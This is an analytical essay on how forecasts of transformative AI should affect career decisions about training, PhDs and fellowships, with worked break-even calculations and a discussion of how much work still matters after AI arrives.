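The effect is stronger for slower projects. Suppose someone can choose between work that pays off now and a ten-year project worth 2.5 times as much if it finishes in time. If the annual chance of transformative AI is equally likely to be 20% or 3%, the project's expected value is 1.06 times that of the immediate work. The ratio is 0.27 in the fast case (20%) and 1.84 in the slow case (3%), so choosing the project is a bet on the slow case. Across both cases, the project has a 58% chance of finishing too late to achieve anything.

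The calculation also assumes that a unit of work counts equally in both cases. If work has more leverage when AI comes soon, the fast case deserves more weight and the long project loses some of its advantage. If work counts twice as much in the fast case, the ten-year payoff keeps 32% of its value instead of 42%. If it counts 2.4 times as much, the payoff keeps 29%, the same as if the yearly chance were known to be 11.5%.

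### Forecasts that keep moving earlier

For several years, most changes to AI forecasts have moved the expected dates earlier. Ord reproduces a graph of the average forecast on Metaculus, in which the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over five years. The survey of AI researchers that produced the 2059 median gave timelines about 30% shorter when its organisers repeated it a year later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts Kokotajlo's median for advanced AI at around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 in December 2022, with the earliest dates reconstructed from what he said at the time. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

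A good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If someone gives a 20% chance of transformative AI arriving by the end of 2031 but is sure they will say 35% in six months, they already have a reason to say 35% now, which raises the multiple for a payoff at that date from 1.25 to about 1.5. If the yearly chance is constant and transformative AI does not arrive, the median date should move later by a year every year. So when the Metaculus median moved from 2060 to 2031 between 2020 and 2026, forecasters were raising the yearly chance by more than the change of date suggests.

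Some evidence suggests that forecasters have been slow to adjust. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked for the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median answers from experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) were all between three and four hours. Todd reports that AI had already passed three hours in April.

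The predictions were more accurate for events outside the AI industry. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. So the record is a stronger reason to bring forward the dates for milestones such as a superhuman AI researcher than for Ord's milestone, which requires the whole world to change.

Mowshowitz thinks many people who revised their forecasts in November were catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier, though he worries some have now gone too far. Tadepalli thinks people are revising their forecasts too quickly. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but later doubted how much of Anthropic's acceleration was due to AI. If the company had also increased the computing power for its experiments at twice the usual rate, that alone could have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24.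 His earlier analysis assumed that AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times faster. He now calculates that a company whose researchers were sped up that much would rather fire 98% of them than give up its best AI models, which he finds implausible. Survey answers from OpenAI researchers about similar trade-offs imply a speed-up factor of only about 1.3.

The trend has also reversed before. Ord notes that Kokotajlo's forecast moved later after 2023, while the forecast of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who has long timelines, moved earlier. In the summer of 2026, a reader commented on the AI Futures Project blog that Kokotajlo had cut his chance of AI that beats top experts arriving by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. Anyone who had extended the trend of 2018 to 2022 would have expected transformative AI well before now.

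A person who suspects that their forecast is too slow can give the fast case more weight without treating it as certain. Suppose the person in the earlier example raises their confidence that the yearly chance is 20% from 50% to 70%. A payoff in ten years then keeps 30% of its value instead of 42%, so the multiple needed rises from 2.4 to 3.4. For a payoff in one year, the multiple rises only from 1.13 to 1.18, and the graduate's break-even gain for a year of training rises from 8% to 10%. The correction therefore gives much more reason to reconsider a ten-year plan than a one-year course.

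## How fast skills grow and when to stop training

The courses in the examples so far had a fixed length, so the person only had to decide whether to take them. Many people can also choose when to stop training. Someone teaching themselves machine learning could apply for jobs after three months or three years. If the risk of transformative AI arriving is the same at every moment, a simple rule gives the best time to stop.

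Skill here means the output a person would produce in a year if they started work today. K is its current level, and r is the percentage by which training currently raises it each year. We assume the person produces nothing while training, stays at the same skill level once they start work, and never retires.

1. With a risk of h per year, the expected wait for transformative AI is 1/h years, which is 20 years at 5% and five years at 20%. The expected wait stays the same however long the person has already trained.
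2. Someone who trains for a little longer, say d years, gives up K × d units of output.
3. Their skill rises by K × r × d, and they expect to use the increase for 1/h years. The extra output is K × r × d / h.
4. The extra output is larger than the loss when r is greater than h.

A person should therefore keep training while their skill's annual percentage growth is above h, and stop when it falls to h. The level of skill cancels out, so the rule is the same for a beginner and an expert. The expert usually stops sooner because their skill grows more slowly.

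In this derivation, h is a continuous rate of risk. A rate of 20% per year gives an 18% chance that AI arrives within a year, because the risk in later months applies only if AI has not already arrived. Someone who has to commit to a whole year at a time needs a gain of h/(1 − h), where h here is the chance of arrival in that year, so the graduate needed a 25% gain when the yearly chance was 20%.

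### A worked example

Suppose skill after s years of training is 1 + 4(1 − e^(−0.5s)). It starts at 1 and rises towards a ceiling of 5, and each year of training closes about 39% of the remaining gap.

| Years of training | Skill | Current growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 47% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 21% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 11% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6% |
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.5% |

Growth equals h when s is 2 × ln((2 + 4h)/(5h)). The last column of the next table compares the person's expected impact with that of someone who starts work immediately and stays at a skill of 1.

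| Risk of arrival per year | Best length of training | Chance that AI arrives before training ends | Expected impact compared with no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3 years | 20% | 3.7 times |
| 20% | 2.1 years | 34% | 2.4 times |
| 40% | 1.2 years | 38% | 1.7 times |

The 5% row is close to what Toby Ord's forecast implies for the first half of the 2030s. The 40% row is near the low end of the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. Even at 40%, a beginner on this curve should train for more than a year, because skill grows quickly at first.

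The rule changes slightly for someone who will retire. With no risk from AI, a person with 40 working years ahead should train until skill growth falls to one divided by the number of working years they have left, which takes 5.4 years on this curve. A 5% risk shortens that to 4.0 years. If AI were certain to arrive in five years, the best length would be 1.6 years. A constant 20% risk has the same average wait, but the best length is 2.1 years because AI might arrive late, leaving more time to use the skills from a longer course.

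Small mistakes about when to stop training make little difference. At a 20% risk, stopping a year too early loses about 10% of the best possible result, and stopping a year too late loses about 5%. Large mistakes about the risk do much more harm. Someone who trains for 4.3 years because they think the risk is 5%, when it is really 40%, expects to achieve only 0.8 times as much as if they had never trained. Someone who makes the opposite mistake and trains for 1.2 years when the risk is 5% still achieves 2.6 times as much, out of a possible 3.7, and can go back to training later.

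The best length of training also depends on how much there is to learn. If the ceiling were a skill of 1.3 instead of 5, approached at the same speed, growth would start at 15% a year. The best length would then be 1.9 years at a 5% risk and zero at a 20% risk.

### Learning on the job

The example overstates the value of training because it assumes that people learn nothing on the job. Only what training adds beyond taking a job immediately should count. Suppose instead that a job moves a person along the same curve, but more slowly than full-time training.

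| Risk of arrival per year | Job teaches nothing | Job teaches at a quarter of the speed | Job teaches at half the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3 years | 1.8 years | 9 months |
| 20% | 2.1 years | 1.1 years | 5 months |
| 40% | 1.2 years | 8 months | 2 months |

If people can learn on the job half as fast as in training, the best length of training falls by more than it does when the risk rises from 5% to 40%. Most of the benefit of training also disappears. The best length of training beats starting work at once by only 1% at a 5% risk and 2% at a 20% risk, while training for 4.3 years at a 5% risk is 9% worse than starting at once. If people learn on the job at more than about three quarters of the speed of training, skipping training is best even at a 5% risk.

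People therefore need to compare how quickly they would learn in each job, since this varies a lot. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Kate, who went straight from university to a non-profit and soon reached a ceiling. That job taught her little after the early period, so her case resembles the first column of the table. She later spent several years in the corporate sector and thinks she would have been better off starting there. The same guide advises people to do something as close as possible to the real work, and says that a random organisation with a great mentor is usually better than a prestigious graduate school with a bad supervisor.

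A separate reason to doubt any expected gain is that AI may automate the skill before the person has had much use of it.

### A doctorate is partly a job

The examples above also assume that trainees produce nothing. Alex Lawsen argues in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* that this is badly wrong for a PhD. He usually thinks of a PhD as an entry-level research job, though the first year or two of an American programme can look much like more school. He mentions Alex Turner's thesis and a paper Collin Burns wrote in the second year of his PhD as examples of useful work by doctoral students.

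In the break-even formula, a is the output a trainee still produces, as a fraction of what they could produce in a job. The trainee gives up only (1 − a) × K × d, so they should keep training as long as skill grows faster than (1 − a) × h. If the risk is 20% and a student produces half as much as they would in a job, the growth rate needed to justify more training falls from 20% to 10%. On the worked curve, the best length of training rises from 2.1 years to 3.1.

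Lawsen adds that people who skip the PhD don't simply get a six-year head start. Some careers require a doctorate or nearly do, so going straight to work means choosing a different career, and the first couple of years of that career often go on learning the basics. He also says that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one, so a student who comes to expect transformative AI sooner can still change course. But he thinks starting a PhD without checking whether one can go straight into the job looks like a mistake.

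*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany, gives reasons to think that both a and r are low. The author believes that most academic papers have no effect on the world and that academics often lack the computing power and access to work on the most advanced models. Learning is also slow when a project takes months or years, a student may meet their supervisor once a week, and nobody knows until long afterwards whether the work succeeded. Companies and non-profits usually offer more frequent feedback, though the author thinks the quality of the mentor matters most.

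The essay accepts that a PhD is a good place to develop research taste, the ability to come up with good ideas and judge them. Someone whose manager chooses their projects gets less practice. If taste is what limits a researcher, r could stay high for years. A commenter on the essay disagreed with its main advice and recommended that anyone who wants to do research take a PhD place if they can get one. The commenter argued that a PhD is the easiest source of funding for people without a doctorate and leaves time for fellowships and other training.

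Before starting the PhD, the author decided to reconsider it along the way and to leave if it was not working. A person would apply the stopping rule the same way. A student who asks every year how much their skill has grown can leave once the growth falls below the hurdle, even if the degree is unfinished. The exception is when finishing itself brings a large gain.

### How fast people learn on average

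People can become much more productive over a career, but on average they do so slowly. 80,000 Hours estimates that output rises two- to fivefold as people advance in a career path, and that most people take around 20 years to reach their peak. That is growth of 3.5% to 8.4% a year. The worked curve reaches 4.7 times the starting level in five years, so it fits only people whose skills grow much faster than in an ordinary career.

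American earnings show a similar pattern. In the survey data that 80,000 Hours quotes, earnings growth falls from 3.3% a year between the ages of 25 and 34 to 1.9% between 35 and 44 and 0.1% between 45 and 54. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, it is 9.2% a year for people with a bachelor's degree and 2.4% for those who did not finish high school. These figures reflect learning at work, and earnings depend on other things besides skill. Still, they suggest that someone in their forties needs unusually good training to improve their skills by even 5% a year, while a recent graduate may do so in an ordinary job.

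80,000 Hours puts the peak age at around 30 in theoretical physics and pure mathematics, 40 in psychology and chemistry, and 50 in history and medicine. In politics, Americans in their sixties are over four times as likely to sit in Congress as those in their thirties. People reach the front of brand new fields sooner because little expertise exists. Much of AI safety and AI policy is new in this sense, but people still rise at the usual pace through the government offices where AI policy is made.

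Bryan Caplan's figures for the final year of college show that education raises earnings in jumps. If a course of n years raises output by a fraction g, it is worth taking as long as the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives is below 1 − (1 + g)^(−1/n). The table gives this limit for several courses, assuming the student produces nothing while studying. Accounting for retirement would lower the limits a little.

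| Course | Gain in output | Highest yearly chance of arrival at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| One of the first three college years alone | 6% | 6% |
| All four college years | 55% | 10% |
| Two-year master's degree, with tlevin's 40% gain | 40% | 15% |
| Final college year | 30% | 23% |

The stopping rule can mislead in cases like this. At a yearly chance of 8%, a new student who looks only one year ahead would see a 6% gain and leave, although the whole degree is worth taking. The rule works when growth slows steadily, but when a large gain comes at the end, the person has to compare the whole course with the immediate path, and repeat the comparison for the years that remain.

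### People who became useful quickly

Some people enter the field much faster than these averages suggest. Daniel Ziegler studied for six weeks before joining OpenAI's safety team. 80,000 Hours also describes Rashida Polk, who decided to work on preventing pandemics after eight years as a nurse. She joined the Horizon Fellowship, which helps people move into US technology policy, and in under two years she was working on congressional hearings about the origins of COVID-19 and about high-risk virus research. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* is by someone who in 2023 expected to need a few years of preparation but got an AI policy job three months after leaving software. The author warns that the story may not generalise.

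Benjamin Todd told Qureshi (2026), in *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, that people without a background in AI can very possibly get into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months.

All three people already had skills that employers wanted: Ziegler could code, Polk knew health care, and the third was a software engineer. Six weeks is therefore the time it takes to redirect existing skill towards AI, and does not include the years spent building that skill. 80,000 Hours makes the same distinction in *AI safety technical research*, where it tells strong software engineers that they could apply for some research roles now, but recommends a top machine learning PhD as the way to become a research lead.

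Anthropic's four-month fellowships in AI safety research don't require a PhD or machine learning experience, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety. In policy, the Horizon programme reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026).

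MATS, an AI safety research fellowship whose initial programme lasts 12 weeks, has published the most detail. It reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts how many fellows have published since taking part. In the most recent cohort it covers, 12 of 87 had published after about six months. Across all the earlier cohorts, the share ranges from 48% to 94%. In one of these, 26 of 42 had published after about two years. Publications are a narrow measure, but the pattern suggests that a researcher can get a job soon after a three-month programme and still need much longer to produce results.

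The programmes choose their members carefully. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 126, or 5.7%, received offers. Earlier publications were among the most consistent predictors of later ones, so some fellows would have published anyway. Comparing the fellows with similar applicants who did not get in would show how much of the fellows' success the programme caused, but nobody has done this. The 63 people on the waiting list would be a natural comparison group to follow.

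An applicant is also unlikely to know beforehand how well they will do. MATS (2026) found that information from application forms explains at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors rate fellows. Coding test scores helped predict who got in but not how mentors later rated them.

Fellows gain access to jobs as well as skills. In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 replies, 32 alumni credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Respondents were more engaged and successful than the average alumnus, so the survey can't show how often the programme works. It does suggest that a programme can suddenly raise a person's output by giving them access to a job, as the final year of college does, and that staying longer may not add much.

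For someone with a long career ahead who produces nothing during 12 weeks of training, the break-even gain is about 5% if the yearly chance of transformative AI is 20%, and 12.5% if it is 40%. Fellows do research while they train, so their break-even gain is lower.

### The claim of a tenfold gain

Longer investments need much larger gains, and Todd has argued that such gains are available. Elmore (2025), who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, wrote in *Enough about AI timelines* that most updates to AI forecasts don't matter to anyone with a strong plan. In reply, Todd agreed that many people should be on paths that build their influence into the 2030s, even if that might be too late. He wrote that people can become about ten times more influential by investing in career capital, organisations or movements, and that this "can easily offset" the risk.

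The table shows how long a delay each gain would make up for if the person achieves nothing during the delay and the immediate path stays flat.

| Gain from investing | Yearly chance of 5% | Yearly chance of 20% | Yearly chance of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14 years | 3.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 5 times | 31 years | 7.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 10 times | 45 years | 10 years | 4.5 years |

If the tenfold figure is right, even a ten-year investment breaks even at a 20% yearly chance of transformative AI. Todd gave no evidence for the figure in the comment, and it covers building organisations and movements as well as personal skills. A movement can gain influence as people join, without the limits on one person's skills, so the gain from career capital alone could be much smaller. Todd's other figures vary widely. In his 2022 calculation, output peaked at 100 times its starting level,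 while the career guide he wrote for 80,000 Hours gives a range of two to five times for progress within a career path.

People on the immediate path also make much of that progress. If someone's output would double over ten years in the job they could take now, and investing would raise it tenfold, the gain from training is only fivefold. That gain makes up for about seven years of delay if transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year.

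The best argument for tenfold gains is that training can open a career that was closed before. 80,000 Hours says that the right job, crash course or connections can sometimes multiply a person's impact many times over, and that many people it advises have become far more successful by investing in themselves. However, its advisers are more likely to hear from the people for whom this worked. The multiple also depends on the starting point, and the people with the most to gain may need the least time to invest. Someone stuck in a job with almost no influence on AI could improve tenfold with a few months of study and a job application, while the graduate with a policy job offer has much less to gain.

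### Whether people act on the rule

Economists derived much of this theory before anyone applied it to AI. Menahem Yaari showed in 1965 that someone who might die, and cannot insure against living too long or too short a time, should add the chance of death at each moment to the rate at which they discount the future. The yearly chance of arrival plays the same part in the models of AI careers. In Yoram Ben-Porath's 1967 model of lifetime investment in skills, people invest most when young and less later, partly because they have fewer working years left to earn the return. A young adult in a rich country has roughly a one in a thousand chance of dying in a given year, so even a 5% yearly chance of arrival is about 50 times the risk these models normally deal with.

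If the theory describes real behaviour, people who expect to live longer should get more education. This is hard to test, because healthier people may also find it easier to study. Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney avoided this problem in a 2009 paper about Sri Lanka, where the risk of dying in childbirth fell by 70% between 1946 and 1953. The fall raised school-age girls' life expectancy without making them healthier at school. The paper compares girls with boys, whose life expectancy was not affected, and compares areas where the risk fell by different amounts. Girls' life expectancy at age 15 rose by 4.1%, and as a result their literacy rose by 2.5% and their years of education by 4.0%.

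Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey studied the opposite change, a shorter future, in a 2013 paper on Huntington's disease. A child of a parent with this brain disease has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation that causes it, and carriers usually fall ill in middle age and die well before most other people. They compared people who started with the same risk and then learned, from a genetic test or early symptoms, whether they carried the mutation. Those who learned they were carriers got less education and less job training. They estimated that cutting life expectancy by 10% reduces college attendance by about 4%. Early symptoms might also make studying harder, which would exaggerate the effect of a shorter life expectancy in people who learned that way.

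The worked curve gives responses similar in size to those in the two studies. When the risk rises from 5% to 20%, the expected wait falls by 75% and the best length of training by 53%. For small changes, that is equivalent to about 5% less training for each 10% cut in the wait. Between risks of 20% and 40%, training falls by about 8% for each 10% cut. Sri Lankan families changed their education by nearly 10% for each 10% change in life expectancy, and people at risk of Huntington's by about 4%. The match is only rough because one study measured years at school and the other college attendance, but both show that people adjust their education to the time they expect to have.

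In 2009, Moshe Hazan disputed the larger claim that longer lives caused the rise in schooling over the past two centuries. In Ben-Porath's model, a longer life makes education more valuable because people work for longer. Hazan found that each generation of American men born between 1840 and 1970 worked fewer lifetime hours than the one before, even though they lived longer and stayed in school longer, and that the pattern was similar in Western Europe. If so, longer lives could not have made schooling more attractive by adding working hours.

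Matteo Cervellati and Uwe Sunde answered in 2013 that total hours are the wrong test. Schooling is worthwhile if people survive through their working years, and survival at those ages improved greatly over the period. Their argument fits the AI case, where each working year is weighted by the chance of reaching it. Hazan's condition would also be met here if work stops mattering when transformative AI arrives, because an earlier arrival would then reduce useful hours.

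It is less clear that people respond the same way to AI forecasts. A genetic test for Huntington's gives an almost certain answer about one person, whereas AI forecasts are uncertain and change from month to month. So far, the evidence that students act on them is mostly anecdotal. Landymore's *AGI In the Sky* repeats a Forbes report about a former MIT student who left university because of the risk from artificial general intelligence and said, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI."

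The article also says that many college students are dropping out to join AI start-ups. They may be leaving for better jobs rather than because they expect transformative AI soon, since a good offer raises what a student gives up by staying even if the technology is decades away. A rise in dropouts therefore would not show how many students now expect transformative AI sooner.

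## How much a person can still achieve after arrival

The former MIT student who feared not living to graduate assumed that arrival would end everything. Similarly, the models so far give every year after arrival a weight of 0. Someone who thinks people will still have useful work to do in a world with transformative AI can replace the 0 with a post-arrival share f, the fraction of a person's yearly impact that remains possible after arrival. If f is 0.25, a year of work after arrival achieves a quarter of what it would have achieved before.

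With probability S, AI has not arrived by a given year and that year's work has its full value. Otherwise, the work has only a fraction f of that value. The year's weight is therefore w = S + f × (1 − S). If f is 0, the weight is just the survival chance, S. If f is 1, every year has a weight of 1, and the forecast no longer affects the decision.

### A small share makes a large difference

Suppose the graduate with the policy job offer considers a two-year course instead. She has 20 years ahead of her, produces nothing while studying, and thinks transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving each year. She counts a year's work at full value only if AI has not arrived by the end of that year.

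The survival chance is 70% for the first year of the course and 49% for the second, so T is 1.19. Over the 18 years after the course, it falls from 34% to less than 0.1%, so L is 1.14. If work after arrival is worthless, the break-even gain is 1.19/1.14, or about 104%, which means the course would have to more than double her output.

If f is 0.25, T rises slightly, to 1.39, but L rises to 5.36, and the break-even gain falls to about 26%. Almost all the extra value comes in the years after the course, because AI will probably have arrived by then.

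| Post-arrival share | Break-even gain, 10-year horizon | 20-year horizon | 40-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110% | 104% | 104% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 62% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 26% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 17% | 8% |
| 1 | 25% | 11% | 5% |

The first few percentage points of f matter most. Over a 20-year horizon, someone who is certain that work after arrival is worthless needs a gain of 104% to justify two years of study, while someone who thinks it keeps 5% of its value needs 62%. A 40% gain, like the one in tlevin's master's degree example, is enough if f is above about 12%.

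Career length also starts to matter again. With f at 0 and a 30% yearly chance of arrival, a person with 40 working years left needs the same gain as a person with 20, since neither expects to work for long before AI arrives. With f at 0.25, the person with 40 years left needs only half the gain that the person with 20 needs.

These figures depend slightly on how the graduate counts the year of arrival. If that year counts at full value, the break-even gain stays at 104% at f = 0 but rises from 26% to 31% at f = 0.25.

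### The gain has to survive as well

At f = 0.25, 79% of the weight of the years after the course comes from work done after arrival. The calculation assumes that the course improves the graduate's work by the same percentage after arrival as before, which may be wrong. For example, she might learn to draft regulations, and AI might then draft them better than any graduate of the course. She could still be useful in other ways, such as by persuading people she knows, but the course would no longer give her an advantage.

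If the training gain disappears on arrival, an f of 0.25 makes the course harder to justify than an f of 0. The graduate gives up two years of work, some of it after arrival, and can recover the loss only in the years before arrival. This raises her break-even gain from 104% to 122%. A high post-arrival share is therefore a reason to train only in things that will still help once AI can do most mental work.

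Training can also raise f. Suppose the graduate's f would be 0.1 in the junior job and 0.25 after the course, perhaps because the course leads to a job where people still make the decisions. She would expect to achieve the equivalent of 4.1 full years of work by starting the junior job now and 5.4 by taking the course, even if the course did not raise her output before arrival.

### Why the share might be close to zero

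The most common argument for a low f is that AI will do the work better. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that AI does the vast majority of paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, so that most human labour has almost no market value. The usual reply is that people have always found new work when machines took over their old work. *Will we ever run out of new jobs?* agrees that earlier fears of mass unemployment were often premature, but attributes this to people's ability to move into new and complex tasks. AI that handles new problems as well as people do would learn those tasks before people could move into them.

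But wages are an imperfect guide to f. A nurse or a musician may earn a good living after arrival because customers prefer a human, but have no influence on how AI turns out. An elected official may keep a great deal of influence even if AI does all the analysis. To estimate f, people in AI policy or AI safety have to ask whether their contribution will still change what happens. For a researcher who contributes ideas and experiments, the answer could well be no, since AI systems would produce far more of both.

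A second argument is that the outcome may already be settled when transformative AI arrives. Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project hold a stark version of this view. In *AI 2040*, they recall their earlier prediction that the race between companies to build AI smarter than humans in every way would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Either outcome would leave almost everyone with an f of 0. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slows it down. Jurkovic thinks that in many of the futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment in time, only a pause or a drastic slowdown within the next 6–12 months would prevent catastrophe. If so, even a one-year course would end too late, and Jurkovic advises most non-technical people in AI safety to drop plans that would take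 longer to have an effect and lobby the AI companies or governments instead.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a more mixed conclusion. They expect rapidly accelerating progress to raise many problems besides AI takeover, including new weapons, ways for small groups to seize power, and the treatment of digital minds. Superintelligence that shares human goals could solve some of these problems, but others will arrive before it does. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AGI and reforms to slow-moving institutions, work only if people start early.

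Their distinction also affects the years before arrival. If superintelligence will solve a problem later, human work on it now also has little value, so T and L both shrink and the break-even gain need not change much. For someone who works on agreements to share power, the years before arrival have a high weight and f is near 0, which makes a long course hard to justify.

People could also lose their influence without any catastrophe. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that labour-replacing AI will entrench those who already hold power, because governments and companies will depend less on the people who now work for them. Money would remain useful because people and firms use it to trade. If this is right, savings could hold their value better than other career capital, and a few years in a well-paid job might prepare a person for the world after arrival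 better than a few years of study. But money couldn't change how AI turns out if the outcome were already locked in.

### Why it might be larger

Others expect people to stay in charge for a long time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without taking control of it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they don't think this requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect society to adopt AI over decades, with more and more human work consisting of supervising it. On their view, experienced people remain useful throughout a gradual arrival, so f is large and a career in AI policy looks much like any other career.

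Cost may also keep people at work. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* defines transformative AI as AI that outperforms humans in all mental and physical labour, but notes that such systems won't necessarily be cheaper than people. It lists kinds of human work that would keep an advantage. But like nursing and music, these jobs raise f only for people whose work in them affects AI.

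A more relevant possibility is that people will reserve the important decisions for themselves. *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, AI development under the plan pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI can beat top experts. Countries then cap and trade computing power so that the economy at most doubles each year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs, and the state pays everyone a dividend.

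In this scenario, f is very low for most people and high for a few. More than nine in ten Americans have no job, but people still set the limits on AI several years after it has overtaken them. Those who negotiate, verify and enforce the limits might have more influence than at any time before. However, Kokotajlo and his colleagues present the plan as a recommendation, and they forecast the extinction or concentration of power described above if it isn't followed. Someone who gives Plan A a 10% chance and expects to be among the few whose work still matters would get an f of about 0.1 from it.

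### The milestone and the share go together

The value of f depends on which milestone counts as arrival. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article which argued that AI was already AGI. By that definition, arrival has happened, and people's work on AI still matters, so f has been close to 1 so far. Ord's own milestone is the point after which he expects plans to be badly disrupted, so f is low almost by definition.

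In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht thinks the most drastic consequences of AI may come only when it moves beyond human-level work to superhuman planning, research and innovation, which is the transition the title refers to. If he is right, a lot of important work may remain after AGI, and someone who uses an AGI forecast as a deadline would discard the years that matter most.

The remedy is to add the expected gap between the milestone and the point where work stops mattering. In the graduate's case, suppose work keeps its full value for some years after arrival and is then worthless:

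| Years of useful work after arrival | Break-even gain for the two-year course |
|---|---|
| 0 | 104% |
| 1 | 104% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 38% |

A one-year gap makes no difference, because it increases the weight of the training years and the later years by the same proportion. A gap helps only if it is long enough to protect work done after the course. A five-year gap, roughly the length of the pause in Plan A, would justify a course that raises output by 40%.

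People can easily mix the two approaches by mistake. A person who takes an early date from a forecast of AI that automates AI research, and an f of 0 from an argument about superintelligence, combines the most pessimistic part of each. The opposite error is to pair the date of a late milestone with the high f of an early one.

### Averaging over possible shares

Nobody has measured f, and the arguments above point in different directions, so most people will find a range of values plausible. Because f enters the weight as a multiple, the average of those values is the right one to use, provided that f doesn't depend on when AI arrives. Suppose the graduate thinks there is a 75% chance that her work will be worthless after arrival and a 25% chance that it will keep its full value. Her f is 0.25, and her break-even gain is 26%. Averaging the break-even gains for the two outcomes would give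 81%, which is the same mistake as averaging them over arrival dates.

A course with a 40% gain then raises her expected impact by 11%. But in the three quarters of futures where nothing counts after arrival, it reduces her impact by 31%. The course is a good choice only because she would achieve so much more in the other quarter, where she has a full career.

If f depends on the arrival date, using its average is misleading. Early arrival leaves governments less time to prepare, so people may have less influence afterwards than if AI arrives late. In that case, f should be lower than average in the years soon after an early arrival. Since those years make up most of the post-arrival time in a 20-year career, the break-even gain would be higher than the one calculated from the average.

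### When the impact comes at arrival

So far, this report has treated a career's impact as the sum of its impact in each year. But for some people, nearly all of it may come in a short period around arrival, when a company decides whether to release a dangerous system or a government has to respond to a crisis. Their impact then depends mostly on how useful they are during that period. Let *q* be the chance that arrival comes during training, *a* how useful a trainee would be in that case, as a fraction of what someone already in the job could do, and *m* how many times as useful the person is after training.

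1. A person on the immediate path has an impact of 1 whenever arrival comes.
2. A person who trains has an expected impact of q × a + (1 − q) × m.
3. The two are equal when m = (1 − a × q)/(1 − q).

Suppose the risk of arrival is 20% a year, as a continuous rate, and the training takes two years. The chance that arrival interrupts the training is 33%. If a trainee is useless at that moment, completing the training must make them about 1.49 times as useful as someone already working to make up for the risk. If a trainee is 80% as useful as someone already working, 1.10 times is enough.

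| Risk of arrival per year | Trainee useless at arrival | Trainee half as useful | Trainee 80% as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 20% | 1.49 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 40% | 2.23 | 1.61 | 1.25 |

The person would need the same 1.49 if their impact came steadily until arrival and they never retired. With a constant risk, the chance that AI arrives in a given year is proportional to the chance of reaching that year without it, so the two methods weight the future identically. Concentrating the impact at arrival therefore favours training only through *a*, because a student who produces nothing in an ordinary year may still be able to leave the course and help in an emergency.

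If transformative AI were certain to arrive in five years and only a graduate's usefulness on that day counted, any course that made her more useful and ended in time would be worth taking. If her work in all five years counted, a one-year course would have to make her 25% more useful, because it would leave her four years to work instead of five. The advice from 80,000 Hours to get into the best possible position before the critical moments applies most strongly to people who think transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in the next few years.

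Some career advice written in 2026 for people in AI policy assumes that a person will have most of their impact in a few critical moments, and that nobody can predict when those moments will come. On this view, people should prepare broadly and stay close to the places where decisions happen. The comparison is with March 2020, when governments had to respond to COVID-19 within weeks. Some of the people who mattered most had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and quick to react.

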